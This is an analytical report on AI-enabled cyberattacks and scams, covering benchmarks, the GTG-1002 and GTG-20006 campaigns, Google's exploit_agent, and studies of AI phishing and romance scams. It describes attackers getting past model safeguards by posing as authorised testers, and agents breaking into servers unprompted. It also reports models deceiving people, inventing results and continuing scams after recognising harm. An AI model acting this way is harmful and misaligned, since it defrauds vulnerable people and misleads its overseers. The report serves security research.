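| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in 22 pieces of software, nearly all of the flaws previously unknown | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware, 226 challenges | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
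| CyScenarioBench | Carry out 10 multi-stage attacks; average success rate over repeated attempts | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | Take over one simulated company network; up to 12 runs | AISI | None | 11 of 11 completed |

Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 78% on that network. They don't measure how much the rate would vary between networks. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so readers can't yet compare them with other companies' models on this range.

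### Why a score can mislead

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs, so the results, like the Hugging Face incident, don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Removing the safeguards is the right way to test for a threshold, because the point is to learn how much depends on them. But Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

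The missing security team could matter a great deal. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps that might give the attacker away, and the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each one. The chance that they notice none of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If the defenders remove the intruder whenever they notice something, a model that always succeeds on an undefended range would succeed about a third of the time. These numbers are invented, but Irregular's tests give some reason to think that stealth is a weak point. Astra succeeded in 52% of its exercises in evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it improved on Sol in everything else. But a security team that doesn't look at an alarm until morning won't stop an attack that is over in five hours.

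Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is, usually because the tester runs out of time or money. If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, notes that the model's performance kept rising as testers let it process more text. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, since better tools or longer runs might reveal more capability.

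Attackers can retry as well. A model that succeeds in only 10% of runs has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent runs, which would cost $600 at $50 a run. But a failed attempt in a real network can alert the victim, whereas a range is reset for each run. Retries therefore help most with work attackers can do on their own machines, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws, and least once they are inside someone else's network.

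### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The claim that defenders do not benefit as quickly as attackers was first tested on a large scale in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free use. It wanted them to find and fix the flaws in their own code before attackers had a model as good.

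According to *Section 3*, the company networks Mythos Preview could take over had weak security and no active defences, and it failed on a range that simulated industrial control systems. It also found no new exploits in a properly configured test environment with up-to-date software. But defenders had only a short head start, because OpenAI put Astra on general sale, with safeguards, five months after the announcement. Astra later solved a harder range than the one Mythos Preview had completed 30% of the time.

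### Who gains more

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. There is good reason to expect some advantage, because software makers have their own source code, which attackers often lack, and can search it before release. If they find a flaw before an attacker uses it, they can remove it for every customer at once. In April, a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Models can also help with repairs. After the tests on the browser and the operating system, Astra wrote reports on the flaws it had found and proposed fixes.

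The counterargument is that finding flaws was never the slowest part of securing software. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Somebody has to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and publish it. Then every user has to install it. Verizon reported a median of 43 days for fixing critical flaws under active attack, and that figure was rising.

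A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench gives a model the old code, the new code and a description of the problem, which is roughly what an attacker has on the day a fix comes out. So Astra's 39.0% on recent flaws is a rough sign of how often such a model could turn a fix into an exploit, at least for this one piece of software.

Suppose a company installs a fix 43 days after it comes out. If attackers need 30 days to work out an exploit from the fix, the company is exposed to that exploit for 13 days. If a model lets them do it in one day, the exposure lasts 42 days. The software maker can't shorten this exposure by writing the fix sooner. Only faster installation helps, and that depends on people who have to schedule downtime and test their systems, or who have forgotten they own the server.

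Safeguards against misuse also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its limits on Astra will block some legitimate security work. Security teams often write a small trial exploit to check that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's scheme for approved defenders. A large software company is more likely to get into such a scheme than a hospital with two IT staff.

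Nobody has measured whether attackers or defenders are gaining more overall, and the evidence differs between defenders. The makers of major software have early access and engineers to spare, so they may well be gaining faster than the people attacking them. Organisations that run other people's software and update it slowly are probably losing ground, and attackers can choose whom to attack. In response to the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

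## How much of an attack the model runs by itself

Autonomy is the share of an operation's steps and decisions that the model handles without a person. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network without anyone choosing its next step. Attackers who use models against real organisations have usually made some of the decisions themselves. The more decisions they have to make, the fewer companies they have time to attack.

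### Four degrees of autonomy

| Degree | What the model does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Answers questions, writes code or messages | Carries out the attack |
| Supervised | Takes actions with software tools | Decides on each action |
| Delegated | Carries out several stages in a row | Picks the targets and reviews the results |
| Unattended | Carries out the work and decides what to do next | Builds the system, starts it and comes back for the results |

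The job scammers who used a model as a translator kept it at the advising level. A coding agent that asks permission before every command is supervised if the person reads the commands. Someone who approves 300 commands in an hour without reading them has in effect delegated the work, so a count of human decisions should include only those where the person might really have chosen otherwise. "No human in the loop" means that nobody intervenes while the system runs, but the system still has an owner who built it, pays for it and wants the stolen data.

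Software that attacks unattended is much older than language models. The WannaCry ransomware spread from computer to computer in 2017 without anyone picking the victims. But a program like that repeats a method its makers built in, and can't get past a computer where that method fails. A language model can read the error message, work out what is different about this network and try something else, so an attack can now keep adapting while nobody is supervising it.

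The model's autonomy in an attack is a poor guide to how much damage the attack does. In one of the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, an attacker broke into a software company and took data belonging to thousands of its customers. Claude helped the attacker understand the company's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk, which is closer to advising than to running the attack. In another case, the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had thirteen agents collecting military contract postings and similar material on a schedule, unsupervised. The agents were close to fully autonomous, but they collected from public websites. The harm from one attack depends mostly on what the attacker gains access to, while autonomy has more effect on how many attacks one person can run.

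### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company calls GTG-1002 tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking.

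The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools and told Claude it was helping authorised testers check an organisation's defences. Claude then studied the targets, exploited weaknesses, moved through networks and collected data. People chose the targets and, according to MSSP Alert's *Google*, stepped in at four to six critical decision points in each hacking attempt. For example, they approved the move from studying a target to attacking it and decided which data to take. This was delegated work, as the table uses the term.

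Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. If that is a share of labour, its effect on scale is easy to calculate. When people still have to do a share h of the labour, the same people can run 1/h operations in the time that one used to take:

- at 80% autonomy, h = 0.2 and they can run 5;
- at 90%, h = 0.1 and they can run 10;
- at 99%, h = 0.01 and they can run 100.

Attackers therefore gain more from automating the last few human tasks than from automating all the earlier ones. At 90% automation, the top of Anthropic's estimate, the group could handle twice as many targets as at 80%, the bottom.

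The estimate may not be a share of labour, though. If a model runs a thousand small checks while a person makes one decision, a count of actions would put the model's share at over 99%. People could therefore have made every important decision in the campaign even if the estimate of 80% to 90% is correct.

Claude also made up some of its results and overstated others. At times it reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic described these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

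### What orchestration adds

Guru and colleagues assigned risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, and gave GTG-1002 the maximum of 100. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from 13 of the 14 categories in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across the whole sample, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27).

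A technique count is the number of different methods someone used. Someone who spends six months asking a chatbot for help with 30 techniques gets the same count as a group whose agent applies those 30 in sequence to a government network. The count leaves out the order and speed of the steps and who decided on each one. MITRE's catalogue had no entries for a model that chains stages together or changes its plan by itself, so Guru and colleagues could not have counted these behaviors.

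Orchestration is splitting an operation into tasks, giving each to a tool or an agent, and using the result to decide what to do next. In an ordinary intrusion, a person does this. For example, they read the output of a scan, pick a server that looks neglected, try a password on it, and see what the password gives them access to. In GTG-1002's campaign, Claude and its scaffold did most of the orchestration.

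In a hypothetical intrusion of 200 steps, a person who needs three minutes to read each result and enter the next instruction spends ten hours. If the model handles the steps and the person makes only five decisions of ten minutes each, the person spends 50 minutes. One operator could then run twelve such intrusions in the time that one used to take, with the same techniques.

Orchestration can also divide work among several agents and continue it across sessions. The Chinese-speaking group had a lead agent assign work to many subagents that ran in parallel. The group also saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could pick up in the middle of a campaign without someone having to brief the model again.

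Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart. That is plausible, but the score of 100 is weak evidence for it. A state-backed group that breaks into government systems would score many points for intent, skill and impact whatever its methods. Using an agent was also common, since 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. The description of what the group built is better evidence, but it covers only one case.

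### The Russian operation that rebuilt its own malware

The attackers who stole the drone vision software went further in automating some of their work. Anthropic calls this group GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. The American and British governments tie Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

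The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's records of what the group did with Claude. To reach particular hotel guests, the group compromised at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi, and Microsoft published its own report on that method in July 2026. Microsoft's report gives more outside support to the account of the theft than to the account of Claude's part in it.

The group's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, then put the new version on servers, ready for use. Other automated workflows registered web addresses for phishing, set up the servers, sent the messages and watched for victims who responded.

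People set the targets and reviewed the results, but Claude's autonomy varied by task within the operation. It maintained the malware almost unattended. In the phishing work, people intervened mainly to refine the written instructions that drove the workflows. The group directed Claude more closely during break-ins, when it ran commands on victims' systems.

A simple calculation shows how much this loop of detection and rebuilding can help the attackers. If a piece of malware works for d days before security products recognise it, and the attackers need r days to replace it, they have working malware for this share of the time:

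d / (d + r)

Suppose, using invented figures, that defenders take 20 days to detect a piece of malware and attackers take another 20 days to replace it. The attackers then have undetected malware 50% of the time. If defenders detect it after 5 days instead, the share falls to 20%. But if agents can replace the malware in one day, the share starts at 95% and the same improvement in detection only lowers it to 83%, so faster detection still helps, but much less than before.

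Anthropic writes that capable attackers can "at least in theory" get past traditional detection faster than defenders can respond, but it gives no figures for how long the rebuilt malware went undetected. The loop also works best against products that recognise known files. A company that watches for unusual behaviour, such as someone exporting a whole mailbox at night, may notice the theft whichever version of the malware was used.

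### Google's first case without a person

*Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, April 2026) reported Google's view that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widespread. By September, Google had described a criminal who used agents to take over a cloud resource, then plan, build and run a campaign to steal login credentials, all in under six hours (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). The agents collected thousands of credentials, according to The Hacker News (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

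On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had for the first time seen threat actors automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no person in the loop. It had found a server that the attackers had left exposed, where they stored their tools and stolen data. The server held a system of several agents, which Google named exploit_agent, connected to both frontier models and models running on the attackers' own machines.

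The system looks for fixes to popular web software. When it finds one, it compares the old code with the new to identify the flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it. Comments in the code were in Russian, which shows at most what language a programmer uses. Data from victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or state.

Accounts differ on how much the system did alone. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that Google's analysts believed AI had run the attack from end to end, with no person involved at any stage. The sentence Otto quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting flaws. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, a report for The Hill, adds that Google had placed the threat at "Stage 5" of its scale, where AI carries out several stages of an attack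 with at least one human operator involved.

The narrower claim has better support. The server held exploit_agent and stolen data, but also ordinary scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and installing webshells (small hidden programs that let an attacker control a web server). One script removed webshells that rival attackers had planted. A person could have used those scripts to steal some of the data, so its presence on the same server does not show that the agent took it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) also quotes a configuration file comment that calls the system a "pilot".

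Even so, going from a published fix to a working attack without a person is a real change from GTG-1002, whose operators had to approve the move to exploitation. Attacks could begin while the owner of exploit_agent is asleep, so defenders lose a delay they could previously count on after a fix comes out.

Instead of building such a system, other attackers can download agentic penetration-testing frameworks, which security testers use to probe clients' networks. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises companies on intrusions in which attackers used these frameworks against real victims. Markovic reports that the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, one of the frameworks, on 13 November. Attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

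Google says these frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity". They leave many traces in network traffic and code, which gives defenders a better chance of catching them. This fits Irregular's tests, in which Astra improved on its predecessor at almost everything except evading detection. Google expects the frameworks to get stealthier.

### Which decisions people keep

GTG-1002's attackers had to check Claude's invented findings themselves, while exploit_agent could do part of its work without a person. Better models are probably one reason for the difference. Another is that the system can test an exploit by running it. If the model made the exploit up, it fails and the system can try something else. GTG-20006's agents could similarly check whether a security product flagged the new malware.

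Models still often produce exploits that do not work. On 21 October 2026, developers released fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably generated them. Trying them one by one would waste a great deal of a person's time, but a machine can test them all.

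There is no quick test of this kind for whether a stolen mailbox contains anything worth reading, or whether a target is worth the trouble it could bring. An agent can give an opinion, but the attackers find out much later, or never, whether it was right. This is probably why the people behind both espionage campaigns chose the targets and reviewed the results themselves. These decisions also depend on what the attackers want, so they may not wish to delegate them even to a model that would choose well.

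On this view, autonomy should spread fastest in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as finding exploits, testing passwords and rebuilding malware. Spies who want a particular secret have more reason to stay involved than criminals who will take any customer database.

### What happened to the criticism of GTG-1002

Anthropic's 2025 report met considerable scepticism. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques it described were all off the shelf. Indicators of compromise are traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* listed these indicators first among the missing details. With them, outsiders could have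 looked for the same attackers and checked part of Anthropic's account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected similar complaints from professional network defenders.

Others doubted that the attack was autonomous. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Independent researchers had found that agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human input, and were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools (*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*).

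The doubt about what agents can do has not lasted. AISI has since watched models take over a simulated network from start to finish. In the Hugging Face incident, agents broke into a real company's servers without being told to, and both the company that ran the agents and the victim published accounts. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the method it had described in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

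None of this shows that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in 2025. Agents may have been less capable then than Anthropic claimed, and reached that level only later. The complaint about missing evidence still applies to GTG-1002, where the estimate remains Anthropic's own. In practice, Anthropic did respond to the complaint by giving indicators of compromise for GTG-20006 and several other groups in its September 2026 report.

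Beaumont was also right that the techniques were familiar, and John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said much the same about the 2026 attacks. But a model can use old techniques without human help, so their familiarity is not a good argument against autonomy.

The charge of marketing is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to Google. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's own AI security product alongside the warning. Both accounts could still be accurate, but the commercial interest is a good reason to want evidence from someone with no product to sell.

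### Counting the reported cases

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) attempts to list every publicly reported cyberattack since 2023 in which the attackers used AI, or credible sources suspect that they did. It includes break-ins and frauds, such as those that use faked voices or video calls. On 17 November 2026, it held 289 cases. AI assisted a person in 197 cases, was semi-autonomous in 67, and ran on its own in 25. These labels correspond only roughly to the four degrees above. "Assisted" covers advising and probably much supervised work.

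| Year | Reported cases | AI assisted a person | AI did attack work itself | Share in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 | 45% |

Daniel Miessler, the security writer who built the ledger, describes the cases in the last two columns as ones where AI was running the attack. That overstates AI's role in most of them, because 67 of the 92 cases since 2025 were semi-autonomous and AI ran on its own in the other 25. Across the whole ledger, AI ran on its own in fewer than one case in eleven. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) gives slightly lower totals, from when the ledger had a few fewer cases.

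There were six times as many reports of AI doing attack work in 2026 as in 2025, with six weeks of the year to go, while reports of assisted cases rose by less than half. Some of this difference could come from changes in what people think is worth publishing. Few people now write a report about a criminal who asked a chatbot to correct the grammar in a phishing message, but attacks by agents still get coverage. If 309 assisted cases went unreported in 2026, and reporting was complete in 2025, the real share of cases in which AI did attack work would have stayed at 16%. That many unreported cases is plausible, so the percentages are a weak guide to how attackers in general behave.

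The rise in autonomous cases, from none in 2024 to dozens in 2026, is harder to dismiss, but closer attention can raise that count too. Providers got better at investigating agents, and Anthropic chooses its most notable and novel cases to publish. Successful attackers whom nobody caught aren't counted at all. So the counts show that autonomous attacks now happen in many places, but not how common they are or how fast they are growing.

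The counts also don't measure damage, because each entry is one operation, whatever its size. IBTimes UK's *It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites. That operation would add one to the total, and so would a single faked phone call to an executive.

The ledger grades each case by the strength of the evidence that the attackers used AI at all. It rates 146 as confirmed, which requires a statement from the provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as the provider's records or recovered prompts. Another 110 have strong evidence, usually because a security firm inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code, and 33 are only suspected. A case can therefore be confirmed even if the claim about how much the AI did alone rests on one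 company's reading of its own records.

Two or more independent publishers reported on only 57 of the 289 cases, about one in five. One publisher reported on another 201, and 31 are known only through an incident database. This is partly because the evidence is split between the provider, which has the prompts, and the victim, which has the damaged systems. A victim often can't tell whether a model was involved, let alone whether a person was approving its actions. Exposed servers like the one Google found can supply some of the missing evidence because they hold both the attackers' tools and the victims' data, but investigators depend on an attacker leaving one open.

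## Fraud and scams run with language models

A fraudster can steal money without getting past a computer's defences, because the victim sends it willingly, believing it is going to a partner, a lawyer or an employer. The fraudster has to win the victim's trust, mostly through conversation, which chatbots were built for.

Fraud is harder than a cyberattack to recognise from a provider's records. An instruction to copy a company's password database gives the provider some reason for suspicion, but a scammer's request to translate "Did you sleep well?" into Indonesian looks harmless. So do most of the hundreds of messages that may follow, although together they can cost someone their savings. Phishing falls between fraud and cyberattacks because it deceives a person, often to gain access to a network.

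### What a model changes at each stage

Scammers have to find someone to contact before they can begin the ping, zing and sting that OpenAI describes, and models can do that research. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), that took a person's workplace or university and field, searched the web and wrote a profile. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Doing the same search by hand took the researchers more than 23 minutes per person.

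Large scam operations often buy advertising instead of doing this research. In February 2026, OpenAI described a network it called Date Bait, very likely based in Cambodia, which advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The scammers used ChatGPT to write the promotional text and a social network's advertising system to find victims. OpenAI thinks the targeting was a key reason people responded.

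When scammers first contact victims, language models mainly help them with language. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked workers, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). From late 2024 they asked 34 insiders about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to write to victims in languages they didn't speak, such as Arabic, Spanish and French, and to polish the tone of their messages. A few operations were also trying out models that wrote a different greeting for each target. Heiding and Lermen point out in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) that such variation weakens filters that look for known fraudulent messages.

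Building the victim's trust takes the most labour. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks or months becoming the victim's partner or friend before suggesting a fake investment. A model can answer at any hour, and the software around it can store what the victim has said about their family or job. A model can also write messages for other fake people. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes WhatsApp groups in which half a dozen accounts appeared to discuss investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors of varying confidence. The scammers had written the whole discussion for the victim to read and translated it from Chinese in one block.

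Models will keep pretending to be human when told to. Gressel and colleagues instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a human, then challenged them in five ways, 20 times each. None of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, admitted to being an AI.

Models play a smaller part in taking the money. They can produce supporting material. According to OpenAI, the network near Poipet used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports, legal notices and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen. But insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff take over once a worker has won a victim's trust, because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation. They push the victim to invest more, invent fees when the victim tries to withdraw, and move the proceeds. The fake trading website is easy to get, and one trafficked worker said a copy cost a little over $200.

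### Experiments with phishing emails

In 2023, language models still wrote less effective phishing emails than people did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked a link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails people wrote using an established method of persuasion.

Heiding and colleagues ran a new test a year later with 101 volunteers, recruited mainly through universities. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that anyone was tracking their clicks. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. An ordinary phishing email got clicks from 12% of its group, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that the AI tool researched, wrote and sent by itself, and 56% when a person checked and corrected the tool's work.

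The experts matched the tool's 54% by sending everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join research projects, which suited almost anybody at a university. The tool wrote a separate email for each of its 25 recipients. Tailoring would probably have helped more with a mixed audience that no single email would suit. The groups were so small that each 54% could be off by about 20 percentage points either way.

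The 2024 study gives better evidence that language models save labour and money on good phishing emails than that they make the emails more persuasive. Researching and writing a tailored email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the tool did it for about four cents.

Heiding and Lermen later tested 108 older volunteers in California, from a seniors' community and a computer club. They had various models write 268 emails, which they sent to the volunteers, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. The rate in the earlier study was 54%, but the two can't be compared directly because the later emails came from templates and went to a different population. No group received emails written by people, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the models added.

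Someone who clicks also does not necessarily lose money. One person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had nearly lost money to a real scam shortly before, but his bank had declined the payment.

### A week of conversation

Gressel and colleagues tested the trust-building stage of a scam. They told 22 participants that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was in fact an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers gave it a life story and a plan for each day based on scammers' playbooks. To seem human, the agent delayed its replies, broke them into short messages and added typing errors. The human partners, university staff with six hours of training, followed a similar plan.

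At the end of the week, participants scored the AI agent significantly higher on trust than the human partners, and they had sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform in a real scam. The agent persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) to install it, and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

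The gap may be smaller against real scammers, who have months of practice and may face punishment for missing their quotas. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. All the participants had agreed to keep chatting, so the experiment skipped the point at which most strangers would have stopped replying. It does show that a model from early 2025 could hold people's trust for a week. Some participants suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

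### Ten models as the scammer

These experiments involved real people but did not ask them for money. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) studied simulated payment requests without human participants. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten current models play a seller who offers free garden furniture online and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from trusting to guarded.

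The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually within three turns. Guarded buyers, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real, traceable person, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the model agreed to act as the seller. Some models persuaded them by inventing an identity. Kimi K3 made up a phone number for a guarded buyer 16 times, and the buyer paid every time.

The models differed greatly in how willing they were. Grok 4.7 refused all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but in 88 conversations it agreed to take payment only on delivery, which protects the buyer as well as refusing does. In 133 conversations across all the models, the seller recognised a possible scam in its messages or private reasoning and took the money anyway. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that it did intend to deliver, although it had no furniture or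 van.

The buyers had instructions to want the furniture and be ready to pay for delivery, so the 61% figure doesn't show how many people would fall for this. The sellers' instructions didn't include the word "scam", and an honest seller might also want the fee in advance. The experiment does show that most of the models would hold the conversation, and that running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per successful payment.

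| Experiment | Participants | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing emails, 2024 | 101 people, mainly from universities | Clicks | 54% for AI, 54% for human experts |
| Phishing emails to older people, 2025 | 108 people | Clicks | 11% clicked at least once |
| Week-long chats, 2025 | 22 people | Trust, and installing a harmless app | 46% installed it for AI, 18% for a person |
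| Delivery-fee scam, 2026 | Ten models, no people | Simulated payments | 61% of conversations ended in payment |

None of the four studies measured money that real people lost, because an ethics board would probably not allow it. Evidence of those losses has to come from actual fraud operations.

### A network of dating apps

The largest automated case that Anthropic has described is GTG-15001, Anthropic's name for the operation. A China-based app studio used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States, and advertised them as fully human. It then used Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people.

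Users swiped through profiles as on any dating app. About three in four profiles were AI personas and the rest were real people the studio had recruited as gig workers, but nothing on the screen showed which were which. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and users bought more with in-app coins. Because users paid to keep talking, the studio earned more from longer conversations, whereas a typical romance scam uses the conversation to prepare the victim for a large payment later.

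The gig workers did things Claude couldn't, such as taking live video calls and following users back on social media, which helped convince doubtful users that the app was genuine. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow. They didn't have to write much, because a small model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. Another company's model made the profile pictures.

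The AI personas ran without supervision. They were instructed to deny being automated, avoid requests for photos or video calls, and lead each conversation through a fixed series of stages. The apps also faked likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or almost 170,000 a day. A person writing one message a minute for ten hours a day would send 600, so the studio would have needed about 280 people typing every day to match it. Claude provided uplift in scale, but Anthropic found no new technique in the case. Anthropic had reported a similar but smaller case in 2025, in which a Telegram bot wrote dating messages for other scammers.

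Anthropic writes that the deception was not visible in any exchange. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, where people knowingly chat with an invented character. The scheme was fraudulent because it promised that the profiles were human and charged for each message, but neither the promise nor the charge appeared in the text Claude received. The instruction to deny being automated was only weak evidence of fraud, because legitimate role-play apps also instruct models to stay in character.

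In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character. Some of the users in these exchanges had said they were seriously ill or in acute distress.

The studio reached Claude through resellers and throwaway accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and the other AI companies involved. Anthropic does not say how much users spent, so it is unclear whether 25,000 people lost a few dollars each or much more.

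### Scam centres with human staff

OpenAI's cases involve far more human work. Date Bait was the most automated of them. Its advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked the target what sort of relationship he wanted and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, automated replies and staff using ChatGPT kept him talking. A "mentor" then persuaded him to complete a series of paid "missions", each more expensive than the last. Finally, the scammers made a last demand, which they called "the kill".

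The Date Bait scam operation ran much like a sales company, with departments for lead generation, reception and supervision. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports that listed each victim and the amount the scammers hoped to take at the end. OpenAI thinks Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

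A second network in the same report, called False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. It posed as law firms that could recover the money and asked for a 15% "service fee" or a deposit first. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate, sometimes asking it to sound like a lawyer, but they also used it to make fake membership cards for a lawyers' association.

The Poipet network, which OpenAI described in July 2026, ran romance, investment and gambling scams, as well as a scam in which workers posed as police and demanded fines. OpenAI found that this network, too, used ChatGPT to create personas and translate messages. Some users also used ChatGPT for office work, such as drafting staff announcements and making advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and a visa.

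These scam centres mostly used the model for advice, while in GTG-15001 it ran most conversations unattended. This helps explain why Poipet's staff had perhaps hundreds of targets while the dating apps had 25,000. The number of targets doesn't show which operation made more money, because a scam centre may take thousands of dollars from one victim. OpenAI's account would also miss any fully automated work that a scam centre ran on an open-weight model.

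### What the loss figures can show

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, received reports of about $16 billion in fraud losses in 2025, roughly 25% more than the year before. Of this, $3.5 billion went to imposters, who pretend to be a bank, a government office or someone else the victim trusts. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which keeps a separate count, lists $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud in 2025 and $929 million to romance and similar confidence scams. The two agencies' totals can't be added together because they collect reports in different ways and some victims may complain to both.

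The latest report from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) was its first to include figures for complaints that referred to AI. According to the trade site PPC Land, there were 22,364 of these out of about 1 million complaints, and they accounted for more than $893 million of the $20.9 billion in total losses, or about 4%.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts AI-linked romance scams at $19 million, about 2% of IC3's total for that kind of fraud. Such a small share is hard to reconcile with the finding that all 34 insiders used ChatGPT every day. The figure depends on victims mentioning AI, and they have no reason to if the fake convinced them. In the week-long experiment, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified the AI partner, but only after the researchers had told them there was one. Many users of the dating apps may still not know that they were defrauded.

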